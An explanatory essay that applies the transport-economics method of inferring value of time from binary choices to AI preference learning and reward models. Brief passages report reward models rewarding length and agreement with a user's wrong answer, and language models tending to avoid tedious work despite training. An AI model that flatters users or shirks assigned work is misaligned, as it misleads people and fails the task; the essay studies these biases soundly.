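# Inferring a reward trade-off from choices: the value-of-time method applied to AI preference learning

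## How does one travel choice put a limit on the value of time?

In transport economics, the value of time is the amount of money a traveller would give up to shorten a journey, usually in pounds or dollars per hour saved. Travellers can rarely buy time by itself, so economists infer its value from choices between fast, expensive ways to travel and slow, cheap ones. Governments use this value to help decide which roads and railways to build. Similar choices have also become important evidence in artificial intelligence. Developers ask people which of two outputs is better and train their systems on the answers, and some researchers now give the systems themselves choices between two options.

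The standard example is a journey that can be made by coach or train. The coach takes six hours and costs £10, and the train takes four hours and costs £30. If a traveller takes the train, she pays £20 more to save two hours, so an hour saved must be worth at least £10 to her. If she takes the coach, she has declined to pay £20 to save two hours, so an hour saved is worth at most £10 to her. Either choice sets only a limit on the value. For example, she would take the train whether an hour saved was worth £11 or £200 to her.

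### From the choice to an inequality

Behind this reasoning is a small model of what the traveller wants. Economists give each option a number, its utility, and assume that she picks the option with the higher one. In the simplest version, utility falls in a straight line as cost and time rise:

U = k − aC − bT

Here C is the cost in pounds and T the time in hours. The coefficient a is the utility she loses with each extra pound, b is the utility she loses with each extra hour, and k covers whatever both journeys have in common, such as the worth of arriving. The train's utility is k − 30a − 4b and the coach's is k − 10a − 6b. She takes the train only if

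k − 30a − 4b ≥ k − 10a − 6b.

The k cancels, leaving 2b ≥ 20a. Since a is positive, dividing by 2a gives b/a ≥ 10. Choosing the coach instead reverses the inequality, so b/a ≤ 10.

The ratio b/a is the value of time. It divides utility per hour by utility per pound, so its unit is pounds per hour. Losing that much money would bother her as much as losing an hour. Small (2012), in *Valuation of Travel Time*, defines it the same way, as the trade-off between time and cost that leaves utility constant. More generally, a trade-off rate is how much of one thing a chooser will give up for one more unit of another. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution.

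Choices can't determine a and b separately, because doubling both leaves every choice the same. For this reason, Mackie, Jara-Diaz and Fowkes warn in *The Value of Travel Time Savings in Evaluation* that the coefficients mean very little on their own, while their ratio has a clear economic meaning.

The £10 in the example is a different kind of quantity. It is the boundary rate, the trade-off rate at which a chooser would be indifferent between the two options on offer:

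boundary rate = cost difference ÷ time difference = (£30 − £10) ÷ (6 − 4 hours) = £10 an hour.

Anyone can calculate the boundary rate from a timetable and a list of fares, before any traveller makes a choice. A traveller's choice shows only whether her own value of time is above or below that rate. Ojeda-Cabral, Hess and Batley (2016), in *Understanding valuation of travel time changes*, describe the boundary as an implicit price of travel time, which the traveller either accepts or refuses.

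Fowkes (2010), in *The Value of Travel Time Savings*, works through a case with the same structure. A traveller from Leeds to Antwerp can fly for €200 return, at three hours each way, or take the train through the Channel Tunnel for €100 return, at eight hours each way. If she flies, she saves ten hours over the round trip for an extra €100, so her value of time is at least €10 an hour. Fowkes points out that in practice one option is often both cheaper and faster, and an analyst then learns nothing from the choice. If the coach traveller's train had cost £8, for example, it would have been cheaper than the coach as well as faster, and anybody who dislikes both spending and delay would have taken it.

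Even when the trade-off is real, one choice limits the value of time only loosely. Taking the train sets no upper limit. Taking the coach sets an upper limit of £10, but zero is a lower limit only if the traveller would rather have a shorter journey, and Fowkes gives the pleasure-boat trip as a case where she would not. He explains that shortening a journey by an hour frees an hour for something else and removes an hour of travelling, which may have been pleasant or miserable. The value of the saving is the worth of the freed hour minus the worth of the hour spent travelling. Suppose an hour at home is worth £12 to her and an hour with a book on a quiet train is worth £4. Saving an hour on that train is worth £8. On a packed train, where she would pay £3 to avoid the hour of travelling, the saving is worth £15. On the boat, an hour afloat is worth more to her than an hour ashore, so the value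 is negative.

So the figure applies to a person on a particular kind of journey, and it may differ from her wage. In the studies that Small reviews, commuters value their travel time at about half their gross hourly pay on average.

### What the step takes for granted

The arithmetic is safe. The move from a ticket to a statement about the traveller needs four assumptions, and each can fail.

This inference requires that she know both options. Suppose she wrongly believed that the train cost £20. The boundary she faced was then £5 an hour, so her choice shows only that her value of time is at least that. An analyst who uses the true fare will instead put the minimum at £10 an hour. Ojeda-Cabral and colleagues see this as a general difficulty with real journeys, because analysts can see the choice but can't easily observe the trade-off the traveller faced, if there was one.

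The options must also differ only in time and cost. For the flight to Antwerp, Fowkes explicitly assumes that an hour in the air counts the same as an hour on the rails and that the traveller has no preference between the modes themselves. If the traveller who chose the £30 train over the coach would pay £8 for the train's comfort, however long the journey took, only £12 of her extra £20 pays for time, and the lower limit drops from £10 to £6 an hour. If each hour on the coach is more unpleasant than an hour on the train, she has a separate value of time for each, and her choice gives only one inequality for two unknowns.

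This inference assumes that the traveller did not choose by mistake. If she boards the wrong vehicle, we infer that her value of time is on the wrong side of the boundary.

The rate also has to be constant over the two hours. If the first hour saved is worth £16 to her and the second £6, she takes the train, because £22 is more than £20. The inference that she values time at more than £10 an hour is then correct for her average but not for the second hour. Small cites an analysis by Ben-Akiva and Lerman in which workers may not have cared at all about cutting the first 20 minutes of their commute.

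### Why governments want the number

A government choosing between a bypass and a railway has to compare different kinds of benefits. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, tells officials to express social costs and benefits in pounds where possible so they can add them up. For transport, the biggest item is often time. Forecasters estimate journey times with and without the scheme, typically for 60 years ahead. Appraisers multiply the hours saved by a value of time, add the other benefits, and divide the total by the cost to get a benefit-cost ratio.

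The Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026) calls travel-time savings the core of many appraisals. Batley, Bates and colleagues (2017), in *New appraisal values of travel time saving and reliability in Great Britain*, describe them as usually the largest single component of the benefits that appraisers express in money. Estimates of the share vary with what the author counts. Hensher, in *Measurement of Valuation of Travel Time Savings*, gives 60% as typical of the user benefits that appraisers traditionally quantify, and Mackie and colleagues, writing earlier about major British road schemes, put it at around 80%. At 80%, an error in the value of time changes the estimated benefits almost in proportion. For a road with a benefit-cost ratio of 2, halving the value of time would lower the ratio to 1.2.

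Revisions of roughly that size occur. *Updating the Value of Travel Time* (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the figures from Britain's last national study, in 2014–15. The study recommended £11.21 an hour for commuting, up from £7.62 in official guidance, and £5.12 for other journeys outside work, down from £6.77. The £10 boundary between the coach and the train falls between the two new averages.

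Planners also need to reverse this inference and predict people's choices from their values of time. Fowkes imagines a toll road that saves drivers 15 minutes for €5, which is a boundary rate of €20 an hour. If planners know how values of time are distributed among the drivers, they can estimate how many will pay the toll, because drivers who value their time at more than €20 an hour will pay and those who value it at less will stay on the old road.

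Evidence for all these values comes in two forms. Revealed preference is evidence from choices whose consequences the chooser bears, as when the traveller at the station pays £30 to arrive two hours sooner. Stated preference is evidence from choices between hypothetical options, usually in a survey. Dekker and colleagues recount that British research in the 1960s relied largely on revealed preference, particularly on how people travelled to work. The national studies since the 1980s have relied mostly on surveys, which let researchers set the boundary rates themselves. In the simplest question of the 2014–15 study, respondents chose between two versions of a journey, one cheaper and one faster, described by time and cost alone.

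### Two-option choices in AI

Many developers of language models use a training method that starts from the same kind of evidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the steps. People read two outputs, from one model or two, that respond to the same request, and they mark the better one. This pairwise comparison records which output they preferred but not by how much. In one comparison, the request was for the name of South Africa's president, and the person preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source over one that named Jacob Zuma. From many comparisons, developers fit a reward model, a second model that scores each output to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.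 The score is a reward, which is a number attached to an outcome or action that developers train a learning system to increase.

One can infer a person's values from comparisons like these. A user who keeps picking the longer and more careful of two answers is accepting more reading time in exchange for accuracy, and one might hope to find the rate at which she trades one for the other, much as an economist does for a traveller.

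An observer can instead infer the reward that the AI system itself pursues. Here the system makes the choices, and "reward" means a number that the observer infers to explain them. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 language models pairs of tasks and made each model start on the task it picked, so that the choice had a consequence. By "preference" they mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, and they leave open whether the models feel anything. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applies economists' statistical models of choice to language models' answers to two-option dilemmas to infer what each model would pay. The reward that explains a system's choices may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid tedious work, although training often rewards them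 for doing it.

The two targets are easy to confuse when an AI system acts for somebody. Suppose a booking assistant buys the £30 train ticket unprompted. If the traveller had bought it herself, her value of time would be at least £10 an hour, given the four assumptions. Because the assistant bought it, the limit applies to whatever guided the assistant's choice. That may be a correct estimate of the traveller's own trade-off, an average over thousands of other people, or a habit left over from training that has little to do with time or money. Which parts of the inference still hold when the choice is between two chatbot answers, or when the chatbot is the one choosing?

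## Does a pairwise comparison limit a reward trade-off in the same way?

It does, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of features the analyst can measure. The traveller's utility was such a sum, with time and cost as the features. For an AI case, suppose a user can set her assistant to answer quickly or carefully. The quick setting takes 10 seconds and gets 80% of her questions right, and the careful setting takes 30 seconds and gets 90% right. Let the reward inferred from her choices be

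R = pA − qT

Here A is accuracy in percentage points and T is answering time in seconds. The weight p is the reward she gains for each extra point, and q is the reward she loses for each extra second. The careful setting is 10 points more accurate and 20 seconds slower, so she prefers it only if 10p − 20q > 0. If she dislikes waiting, q is positive, and dividing by 10q gives p/q > 2.

The ratio p/q is her trade-off rate, the number of seconds she will wait for one more point of accuracy. She gives up time here, as the traveller gave up money, and the boundary rate is 20 seconds ÷ 10 points = 2 seconds a point. Her choice again limits the rate on one side only, but another choice can limit it on the other. Suppose a thorough setting takes 60 seconds and gets 95% right, and she prefers the careful setting to it. She has refused to wait 30 seconds more for 5 points, so p/q < 6. Together, her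 choices put the trade-off rate between 2 and 6 seconds a point.

Accuracy in this example is an average over many questions, and any single answer is a gamble. That makes little difference to the method. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) shows that a preference between two gambles gives the same kind of inequality, with each feature replaced by its expected value.

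### Half-spaces and cones

With many features, it is easier to write the weights as a list, w = (w₁, …, wₙ), and the differences between option B and option A as another list, d = (d₁, …, dₙ). A chooser with these weights prefers B to A exactly when

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > 0.

For the quick and careful settings, w is (p, −q) and d is (10, 20).

Each such comparison rules out half of the possible weights, because reversing every sign in a set of weights that satisfies the inequality gives a set that violates it. The remaining weights fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through zero. A chooser whose weights lay exactly on the boundary would be indifferent between the options. With two features, the boundary is a line. If we plot p against q, the user's first choice leaves only the weights above the line p = 2q, and her second leaves only those below p = 6q.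 The weights that fit both choices form a wedge between the two lines, where p/q is between 2 and 6.

With three or more features, the weights consistent with every comparison form a cone, a set of rays that all start at zero. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which option scores higher, so if one point on a ray is consistent with the comparisons, the whole ray is.

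Scaling all the differences by the same factor does not move the boundary. A setting that offered 20 more points for 40 more seconds would test the user at the same 2 seconds a point. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) states that, for people with linear rewards, the direction of the list d determines who prefers B, while its length affects only how heavily the comparison counts when developers fit a reward to the data. For a chooser who never makes mistakes, the small and large versions of a question are equally informative.

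Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use this geometry to build a reward function. In their car-journey example, the features include the trip's duration in seconds and its cost in dollars. The algorithm generates two hypothetical journeys, a person picks the better one, and the algorithm discards the weights that the answer rules out. It chooses each pair to split the remaining weights roughly in half. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of features, and each halving of the permitted error adds a roughly constant number of questions. The output is the whole set of weights that fit the answers. A single mistaken answer can discard the true weights, and the algorithm cannot recover them.

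### What a third feature does to the limits

Suppose now that the assistant's settings also differ in the length of their answers. The careful setting writes 200 words more than the quick one, and the thorough setting writes 100 words more than the careful one. The user may like longer answers or resent them. Let s be the reward she gains with each extra hundred words, which may be negative. Her two choices now imply that

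10p − 20q + 2s > 0 and 5p − 30q + s < 0.

To put everything in seconds, divide by q. Let v = p/q as before, and let u = s/q, the seconds she would wait for a hundred more words. The inequalities become

2 − 0.2u < v < 6 − 0.2u.

If she doesn't care about length, u is zero and the old limits return. If she would wait 10 seconds for a hundred more words, the limits on v are 0 and 4. If the analyst knows nothing about u, the two choices set no limits on v at all. Three very different users would make them:

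| User | Seconds she would wait for one more point of accuracy (v) | Seconds she would wait for 100 more words (u) | Careful setting's advantage over quick, in seconds | Thorough setting's advantage over careful, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants accuracy, ignores length | 4 | 0 | +20 | −10 |
| Wants length, ignores accuracy | 0 | 20 | +20 | −10 |
| Wants accuracy, hates length | 20 | −80 | +20 | −10 |

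These users are indistinguishable because, in both comparisons, every 5 points of accuracy come with 100 words. With a thousand more pairs of this kind, the analyst could estimate v + 0.2u very precisely but still not know how much of it was due to accuracy.

If the features change only roughly in step, part of the limit remains. Suppose the thorough setting writes 50 more words than the careful one, instead of 100. The upper limit on v then rises from 6 to 10. The lower limit still disappears, because a user who did not care about accuracy could make both choices if she would wait between 10 and 60 seconds for 100 more words.

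Comparisons between equally accurate answers help. Suppose the user is offered two such answers, one of them 200 words longer and 10 seconds slower, and she takes the shorter. Then u is below 5. If she is next offered a similar pair in which the shorter answer is 10 seconds slower, and she takes the longer, then u is above −5. With the original word counts, v must now lie between 1 and 7. These four choices give a wider range than two did when length didn't matter.

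Transport economists face the same difficulty when they add safety or comfort to a survey question. Dekker and colleagues write that the boundary value of time becomes meaningless when there are several attributes, because a traveller who accepts a higher fare may be buying safety as well as time. The choice still has a boundary, but it is a surface involving several trade-offs, so no single rate describes it.

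### What perfect answers leave open

Even if a user answered every possible question without a mistake, her answers would not determine the overall size of her reward, just as the traveller's choices did not. Shi and Knox therefore consider only the direction of the weight vector, so a reward with n features has n − 1 unknowns. With two features, the only unknown is the ratio of their weights.

The missing scale doesn't affect the trade-off rate, but it matters in training, where developers weigh the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the reward by some number has the same effect as dividing the penalty by it. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce language models that behave differently.

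In practice, developers obtain a scale by assuming a formula for how often people choose an option that is only slightly better than the other. The usual formula is the logit model, which a later section explains. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) leaves the formula unknown, as some econometricians do, and the scale of the reward then cannot be separated from the shape of the formula.

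We also can never infer from comparisons a constant added to both options, such as the value the traveller places on arriving. Raters normally compare answers to the same request, so each request has its own unknown constant.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example in which an owner can keep or replace an engine. The true rewards for keeping and replacing it are 1.0 and −0.5 at low mileage, and 0.2 and −0.5 at high mileage. Rawat calculates how often a system trained by a common preference-learning method would choose each action, then infers the rewards from those frequencies. The inferred rewards are 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The differences between keeping and replacing are correct, at 1.5 and 0.7. But the inferred reward for keeping the engine is slightly lower at low mileage than at high mileage,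 although the true reward is five times as large at low mileage.

A developer would make the same error by concluding that a chatbot did better on a medical question than on a poem because the reward model scored the medical answer higher. If people compared medical answers only with each other and poems only with each other, their comparisons don't establish a common zero for the two scores.

### When the options differ in something nobody measured

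In the assistant example, the analyst knew that length varied. An analyst who had not recorded length would use the two-feature inequalities and report that all three users in the table would wait between 2 and 6 seconds for a point of accuracy, even though the user who wants only length would wait zero seconds.

British researchers ran into this problem when they tried to check survey results against real journeys. The Department for Transport's *Provision of market research for value of travel time savings and reliability* (2015), the report of the 2014–15 national study, explains that drivers in Britain seldom face a real choice between paying more and arriving sooner, except at a few river crossings and on one toll road. Passengers on some rail routes into London could choose between competing operators, so the researchers collected train choices instead, on routes from Birmingham, from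 Peterborough, and from Stoke-on-Trent, Stafford and Rugby.

Dekker and colleagues report that the analysts found it hard to separate the value of time from passengers' preferences between the operators, and that the check was only moderately useful. The operators also used different stations, so a passenger who paid more for a faster train may have been paying partly to arrive nearer her office. In hindsight, Dekker and colleagues judge the dataset too small and not rich enough.

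They think the problem can be solved, and they cite many academic studies that have separated people's liking for a mode of transport from their value of time. If one operator's trains are always faster and more expensive, a preference for that operator looks the same as a willingness to pay for speed, so separating the two requires some choices in which its trains are slower or cheaper.

Simplifying the question can make it ambiguous, which limits it as a remedy. The main 2014–15 survey question mentioned only time and cost. According to Dekker and colleagues, later work on congestion showed that neither respondents nor analysts could be sure what traffic conditions the stated travel time referred to. If one respondent pictured an hour in a traffic jam and another pictured an hour on an open road, they would be answering different questions.

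Length causes more trouble than any other attribute when people compare chatbot answers. Good answers often need more words, so raters who care only about quality will often choose the longer one, and a reward model can predict their choices fairly well by rewarding length itself. Raters in a hurry may also take length or neat formatting as a sign of quality. Developers who assume that these raters judged quality will train their systems to produce longer and neater answers. Lamparth and colleagues note that comparisons alone may not distinguish a feature that matters from one that only accompanies it.

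Comparisons are most useful for telling them apart when length and preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects such cases from a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. It keeps pairs in which the rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that relies on length will tend to get these pairs wrong.

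Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, instead built their own comparisons from school mathematics problems, whose answers could be checked. For each problem they produced a correct answer averaging 171 words, an incorrect answer averaging 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. They then measured how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. Padding does not affect whether an answer is correct, so it should not have changed the result.

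It changed the result for all five. The oldest, built on a language model called DeBERTa, usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was padded, but did no better than chance when it was short. Anyone who had tested it only with the correct answers padded would have concluded that it could recognise correct mathematics. Several newer models had been trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, and they penalised length enough to favour short wrong answers over long correct ones.

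Attributes other than length also distorted the reward models' scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks as other features that can raise an answer's score without making it more helpful.

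Fein and colleagues also proposed a correction. Before a reward model scores an answer, it converts the text into a long list of internal numbers. They averaged these lists separately for the padded correct answers and the short correct answers, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then removed that direction from each new answer's list before the model computed the score.

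On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, the correlation between length and score for the DeBERTa model fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the corrected models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the share of correct choices rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method worked well for length but failed for flattery. It could not reduce the models' reward for agreeing with a user's wrong answer without also weakening their preference for agreement with a right one, or causing some other loss.

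A cruder correction did more damage. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model to score highly with a reward model, but subtracted a fixed amount from the score for every hundred tokens (fragments of words) in an answer. With the largest deduction, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the share of factual questions the model answered correctly on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%, and its average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the deduction left accuracy and confidence at their starting levels, so the deduction caused the change. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes words and already scores poorly with reward models. They had set the weight on length by hand, but they still did not know the weights on the features that accompany length.

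### Reward models without named weights

In the assistant example, the analyst chose the features and could read the trade-off rate directly from their weights. That isn't possible with a typical reward model for chatbots, which is a language model retrained to output a single score. The larger ones that Fein and colleagues tested have eight billion internal weights, none of which is the weight on accuracy or length.

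One could fit a weighted sum to the reward model's scores by collecting many answers, measuring their accuracy and length, and finding the weights that best reproduce the scores. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature's influence in this way, and stress that the weights depend on the collection of answers as well as on the reward model.

They show how this can mislead by retesting a published length correction based on the overall trend across answers to many requests. The correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different requests were pooled. But when they compared only answers to the same request, four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Training depends on comparisons between answers to the same request, so the pooled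 correlation was the wrong measure.

The alternative is to change one attribute of an answer, keep the rest the same, and measure how the reward model's score changes. Suppose that correcting a factual error raises the score by 0.6, and that adding a hundred words raises it by 0.2. Under this reward model, the correction is worth 300 added words. The unknown constant and scale don't affect this figure, because the constant cancels in each difference and the scale cancels in the ratio.

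However, the figure applies only to that answer. In a weighted sum, adding a hundred words is worth the same whether the answer already has 50 words or 900. A neural reward model has no such restriction, so an analyst may find a different trade-off rate for every answer and every request. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that the average effect of adding an attribute to answers that lacked it could differ substantially from the average effect of removing it from answers that had it.

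Changing one attribute at a time is also difficult. Reber and colleagues warn against comparing the average scores of answers with and without the attribute. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typing errors than the positive ones, for example, a reward model that penalizes typing errors will appear to penalize negative reviews. To avoid this, they had a language model rewrite each answer with instructions to change only the attribute, but it also tended to correct typing errors.

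Reber and colleagues rewrite every answer twice, so that the unwanted changes a rewrite introduces cancel out. Suppose the original is a positive review with typing errors. The first rewrite makes it negative and also removes the errors, and the second makes it positive again, still without errors. Comparing the two rewrites isolates the effect of sentiment, which a comparison with the original would mix with the effect of spelling. Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the correct average effect if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score separately from the attribute under study. The second condition would fail if the reward model lowered the score more for typing errors in negative reviews than in positive ones.

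The analyst must also define the attribute. Reber and colleagues observe that "make this more helpful" and "make this more helpful by adding relevant information" are different instructions and so measure different attributes. The second will usually make the answer longer. To estimate the trade-off rate between helpfulness and length, the analyst must first decide whether those extra words count toward helpfulness.

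## What narrows the range: a survey, or more varied choices?

The traveller chose the £30 train over the £10 coach, so her value of time could be anything above £10 an hour. To find an upper limit, an economist needs to see her refuse a faster option at a higher boundary rate. Any choice with a suitable boundary rate would do, whether real or invented for a survey. The usual argument for surveys is that real journeys rarely offer this second choice, but they sometimes could. If the train fare rose to £40 at Christmas and she took the coach, the boundary rate would be £30 ÷ 2 hours = £15 an hour. Assuming that she values time the same at Christmas, her two real choices would put the value between £10 and £15 an hour.

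### Why British researchers turned to surveys

Early British estimates of the value of time, such as Beesley's in 1965, came from journeys that people actually made. *Estimating values of time from revealed preference data* (Fox, Ó Súilleabháin and Brazil) cites a collection of 243 British studies from 1960 to 2008. Of the studies from before 1980, 92% used real choices. Over the whole period, only 31 did, and the other 212 used surveys.

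Dekker and colleagues give two main reasons for the change. Researchers had too little data on real choices, and in the data they had, travel time and cost were highly correlated. These problems were worse because Britain had few roads where a driver could pay to arrive sooner.

The correlation is a problem even with plenty of data. Suppose that on every route into a city, the train costs 20p a mile more than the bus and saves a minute a mile. A commuter who lives five miles out can pay £1 to save five minutes, and one who lives 20 miles out can pay £4 to save 20 minutes. Every commuter faces the same boundary rate of £12 an hour. The choices of ten thousand commuters would show what share value time at more than £12 an hour, but not how much more. Watching one commuter for a year would reveal no more about her value of time than her first journey did, unless she changed her mind or made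 a mistake.

Fox and colleagues describe a related difficulty in a model of travel in London. For shopping and several other kinds of trip, cost seemed to have too little influence on people's choices, which made the implied values of time too high. The modellers had to take the sensitivity to cost from other sources. One cause of the problem was the correlation between time and cost. Another was retired people who drove although they could have used public transport for free. If an analyst can't measure why these people prefer the car, their choices make cost look unimportant.

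By the time of the first national study, published in 1987, surveys were the cheaper solution. Fox and colleagues recount the study's argument that a survey could achieve acceptable margins of error with an affordable sample, partly because each respondent makes several choices.

### How five questions can leave a range of £1.25

A survey lets the researcher choose the boundary rates. Suppose we know that a traveller's value of time lies between £0 and £40 an hour, and that she answers without error. We first offer to save her an hour for £20. Whichever option she takes, half of the range is gone, and we can place the next question in the middle of what remains. If her value of time is £13 an hour, the questions go like this:

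| Question | Extra cost of arriving an hour sooner | Her choice | Remaining range, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | Slow | £0 to £20 |
| 2 | £10 | Fast | £10 to £20 |
| 3 | £15 | Slow | £10 to £15 |
| 4 | £12.50 | Fast | £12.50 to £15 |
| 5 | £13.75 | Slow | £12.50 to £13.75 |

After n questions the range is £40 ÷ 2ⁿ, so five questions leave £1.25 and twelve leave about a penny. Where the boundary rates fall matters as much as the number of questions. Five evenly spaced boundary rates fixed in advance would divide the £40 into six bands of £6.67 each, and it would take 31 to guarantee a range of £1.25. Five questions with boundary rates all above £30 would leave this traveller's range at least £30 wide.

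The same arithmetic works for real choices. A railway that charged her those five fares on five days would learn the same thing from her ticket purchases, and she would have a stronger reason to choose carefully. But a survey lets a researcher set the fares without having control over real ticket prices.

In a survey, the researcher can also vary time and cost independently. *A prestudy on the value of travel time* (Mabit, Pilegaard and colleagues, 2025), a report on how Denmark might update its travel-time values, lists this among the main arguments for surveys.

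But a carelessly designed survey can bring the correlation back. Many surveys start from a journey the respondent recently made and change its time and cost by set percentages, which keeps the options plausible. The time saving then grows with the length of the journey, so an analyst may confuse the two effects. Dekker and colleagues therefore recommend offering both large and small savings on journeys of every length.

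### Respondents who never switch

Suppose a survey offers a respondent boundary rates of £4, £6, £8, £10 and £12 an hour, and she takes the faster option every time. Her choice at £12 shows that she values her time at £12 an hour or more, and the other four answers add nothing. A respondent who always takes the cheaper option gives only an upper limit, of £4. Like the traveller at the coach station, each respondent gives only one limit, despite answering five questions.

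In the British study of 2014–15, 26% of respondents always chose the cheaper option or always chose the faster one, compared with 7% in the Dutch national study of 2022. Dekker and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the design. The British survey asked each person five questions about time and cost alone, and did not require the five boundary rates to span any particular range, so they could fall close together. The Dutch survey asked eight. Some of its boundary rates came from preset bands that covered a wider range than other national studies had offered, and others were close to the value the researchers expected. The wide range helps bound unusually high or low values, and the rates near the expected value narrow the range for everyone else, but it is hard to do both with only five questions.

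The two studies also differed in other ways. The Dutch researchers recruited about 80% of their respondents from an internet panel, while the British team found most of theirs by stopping people during journeys. We therefore can't attribute the whole fall from 26% to 7% to the choice of boundary rates.

Not everyone who never switches has an extreme value of time. Some may look only at the journey times and ignore the fares, so we would learn nothing more about them from a higher boundary rate. For those who do have very high values, the survey doesn't show how high those values are, which can greatly affect a national average.

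### Randomised prices and waits at Lyft

*The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments at Lyft, an American ride-hailing company that could vary the offers it made to real customers. The two experiments together covered 3.7 million customers and 14.8 million sessions. In each session, a customer opens the app, sees a price and a waiting time, and decides whether to request a ride.

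Lyft's ordinary records would have been a poor basis for estimating the value of time. The company raises its prices when many people want rides and few drivers are free, which is also when waits are long. On a rainy evening, a customer may accept a high price and a long wait because she has no other way home. An analyst who compared rainy evenings with dry ones would wrongly conclude that customers hardly mind high prices or long waits.

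The first experiment removed this problem by randomising both price and wait. It ran for eight weeks in December 2015 and January 2016, in nine cities, with 720,059 customers and about 5.2 million sessions. Lyft assigned each customer to one of six groups, which combined a low, normal or high price with a normal or longer wait. It changed the price by adjusting the surcharge it already applied at busy times. The surcharge averaged 3.6% for customers with low prices, 10.0% for normal prices and 16.3% for high prices. Lyft lengthened the wait by removing the nearest drivers from the customer's queue, which added about 1.6 minutes on average.

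Comparing whole groups of customers gives a boundary rate, which a single session can't provide because nobody recorded what the customer would have done instead of taking the ride. Customers with a low price and a longer wait saw fares about 6% below normal, or roughly 80 cents off the average fare of $13.83, in exchange for 1.6 more minutes of waiting. This gives a boundary rate of about $30 an hour. These customers requested rides slightly more often than customers with a normal price and wait, so the discount more than made up for the delay. For customers as a whole, an hour was therefore worth less than about $30.

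Goldszmidt and colleagues get a much closer estimate by using all six groups to calculate two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in requests that follows a 1% change in the price or the wait. The price elasticity was −0.59 and the time elasticity was −0.043, so customers responded much more strongly to a 1% rise in price than to a 1% rise in waiting time. But 1% of the average wait of 3.08 minutes is less than two seconds. Converting both to their own units gives

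value of time = (0.0427 ÷ 0.5942) × ($13.83 ÷ 3.08 minutes) ≈ $0.32 a minute.

Before rounding, the estimate is $19.38 an hour, with a standard error of $1.39. The second experiment, in 2017, varied only the waits. It again gave a time elasticity of −0.043, but it could not have produced a value of time by itself, because without random changes in price, the effect of waiting could not be converted into dollars.

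The estimate measures the value of time spent waiting, which some customers can use to finish an email or put on their shoes. Goldszmidt and colleagues assume that an extra minute of waiting counts the same as an extra minute in the car, and acknowledge that no experiment has tested this. The estimate is also an average across customers, whereas the five survey questions narrowed the range for one person. Still, the experiments show that the value can be estimated precisely without a survey. Lyft's customers made ordinary decisions about real rides, and the estimate was precise because the company had varied price and waiting time independently.

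### Can a national study do the same?

Dekker and colleagues consider such experiments impressive but unsuitable for national studies. The experiments depend on researchers controlling the setting. A national study has to value many more kinds of time than the wait for a car, such as time on a crowded train or in a traffic jam, and no single company sets the prices of all of these.

A government can sometimes obtain the control that Lyft had, at least for driving. Mabit and colleagues describe a Danish trial of road charges, from 2023 to 2025, in which families paid to drive. The charge depended on whether the road was in a city centre, a suburb or elsewhere in the country, and on whether the trip was at a peak hour. It also changed over time for each family and differed at random between families. Mabit and colleagues expected the trial to yield about 800,000 trips by some 2,000 families,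 all recorded by GPS.

The charge depended on whether the road was in a city centre, a suburb or elsewhere in the country, and on whether the trip was at peak hour. It also changed over time for each family and varied randomly between families. Mabit and colleagues expected the trial's GPS data to cover about 800,000 trips by some 2,000 families.

GPS has revived interest in studying real choices. Dekker and colleagues report on a study in Yorkshire and the Humber that tracked people's journeys for two weeks and produced values of time similar to those of the 2014–15 national survey. Tracking shows precisely where people went and how long they took, but usually not what they paid or why they were travelling. Analysts must also work out the times and costs of the options travellers rejected. Tracking also doesn't vary the fares. Dekker and colleagues think very large datasets may overcome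 some of the correlation between time and cost, but not all of it.

They recommend that Britain first check its survey results against tracked journeys, then give real choices a larger role if the check succeeds. Mabit and colleagues recommend that Denmark use both kinds of evidence.

### Choosing the next comparison for an AI system

AI developers can also record the choices people happen to make or arrange the comparisons themselves. Suppose a company offers only the quick and careful settings for the assistant in the earlier example, and logs which one each user picks. Every entry has the same boundary rate of 2 seconds a point, so a million entries are as limited as the commuters' journeys at £12 an hour. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) similarly object that indirect signals of preference are noisy and that developers can't control which subjects they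 cover.

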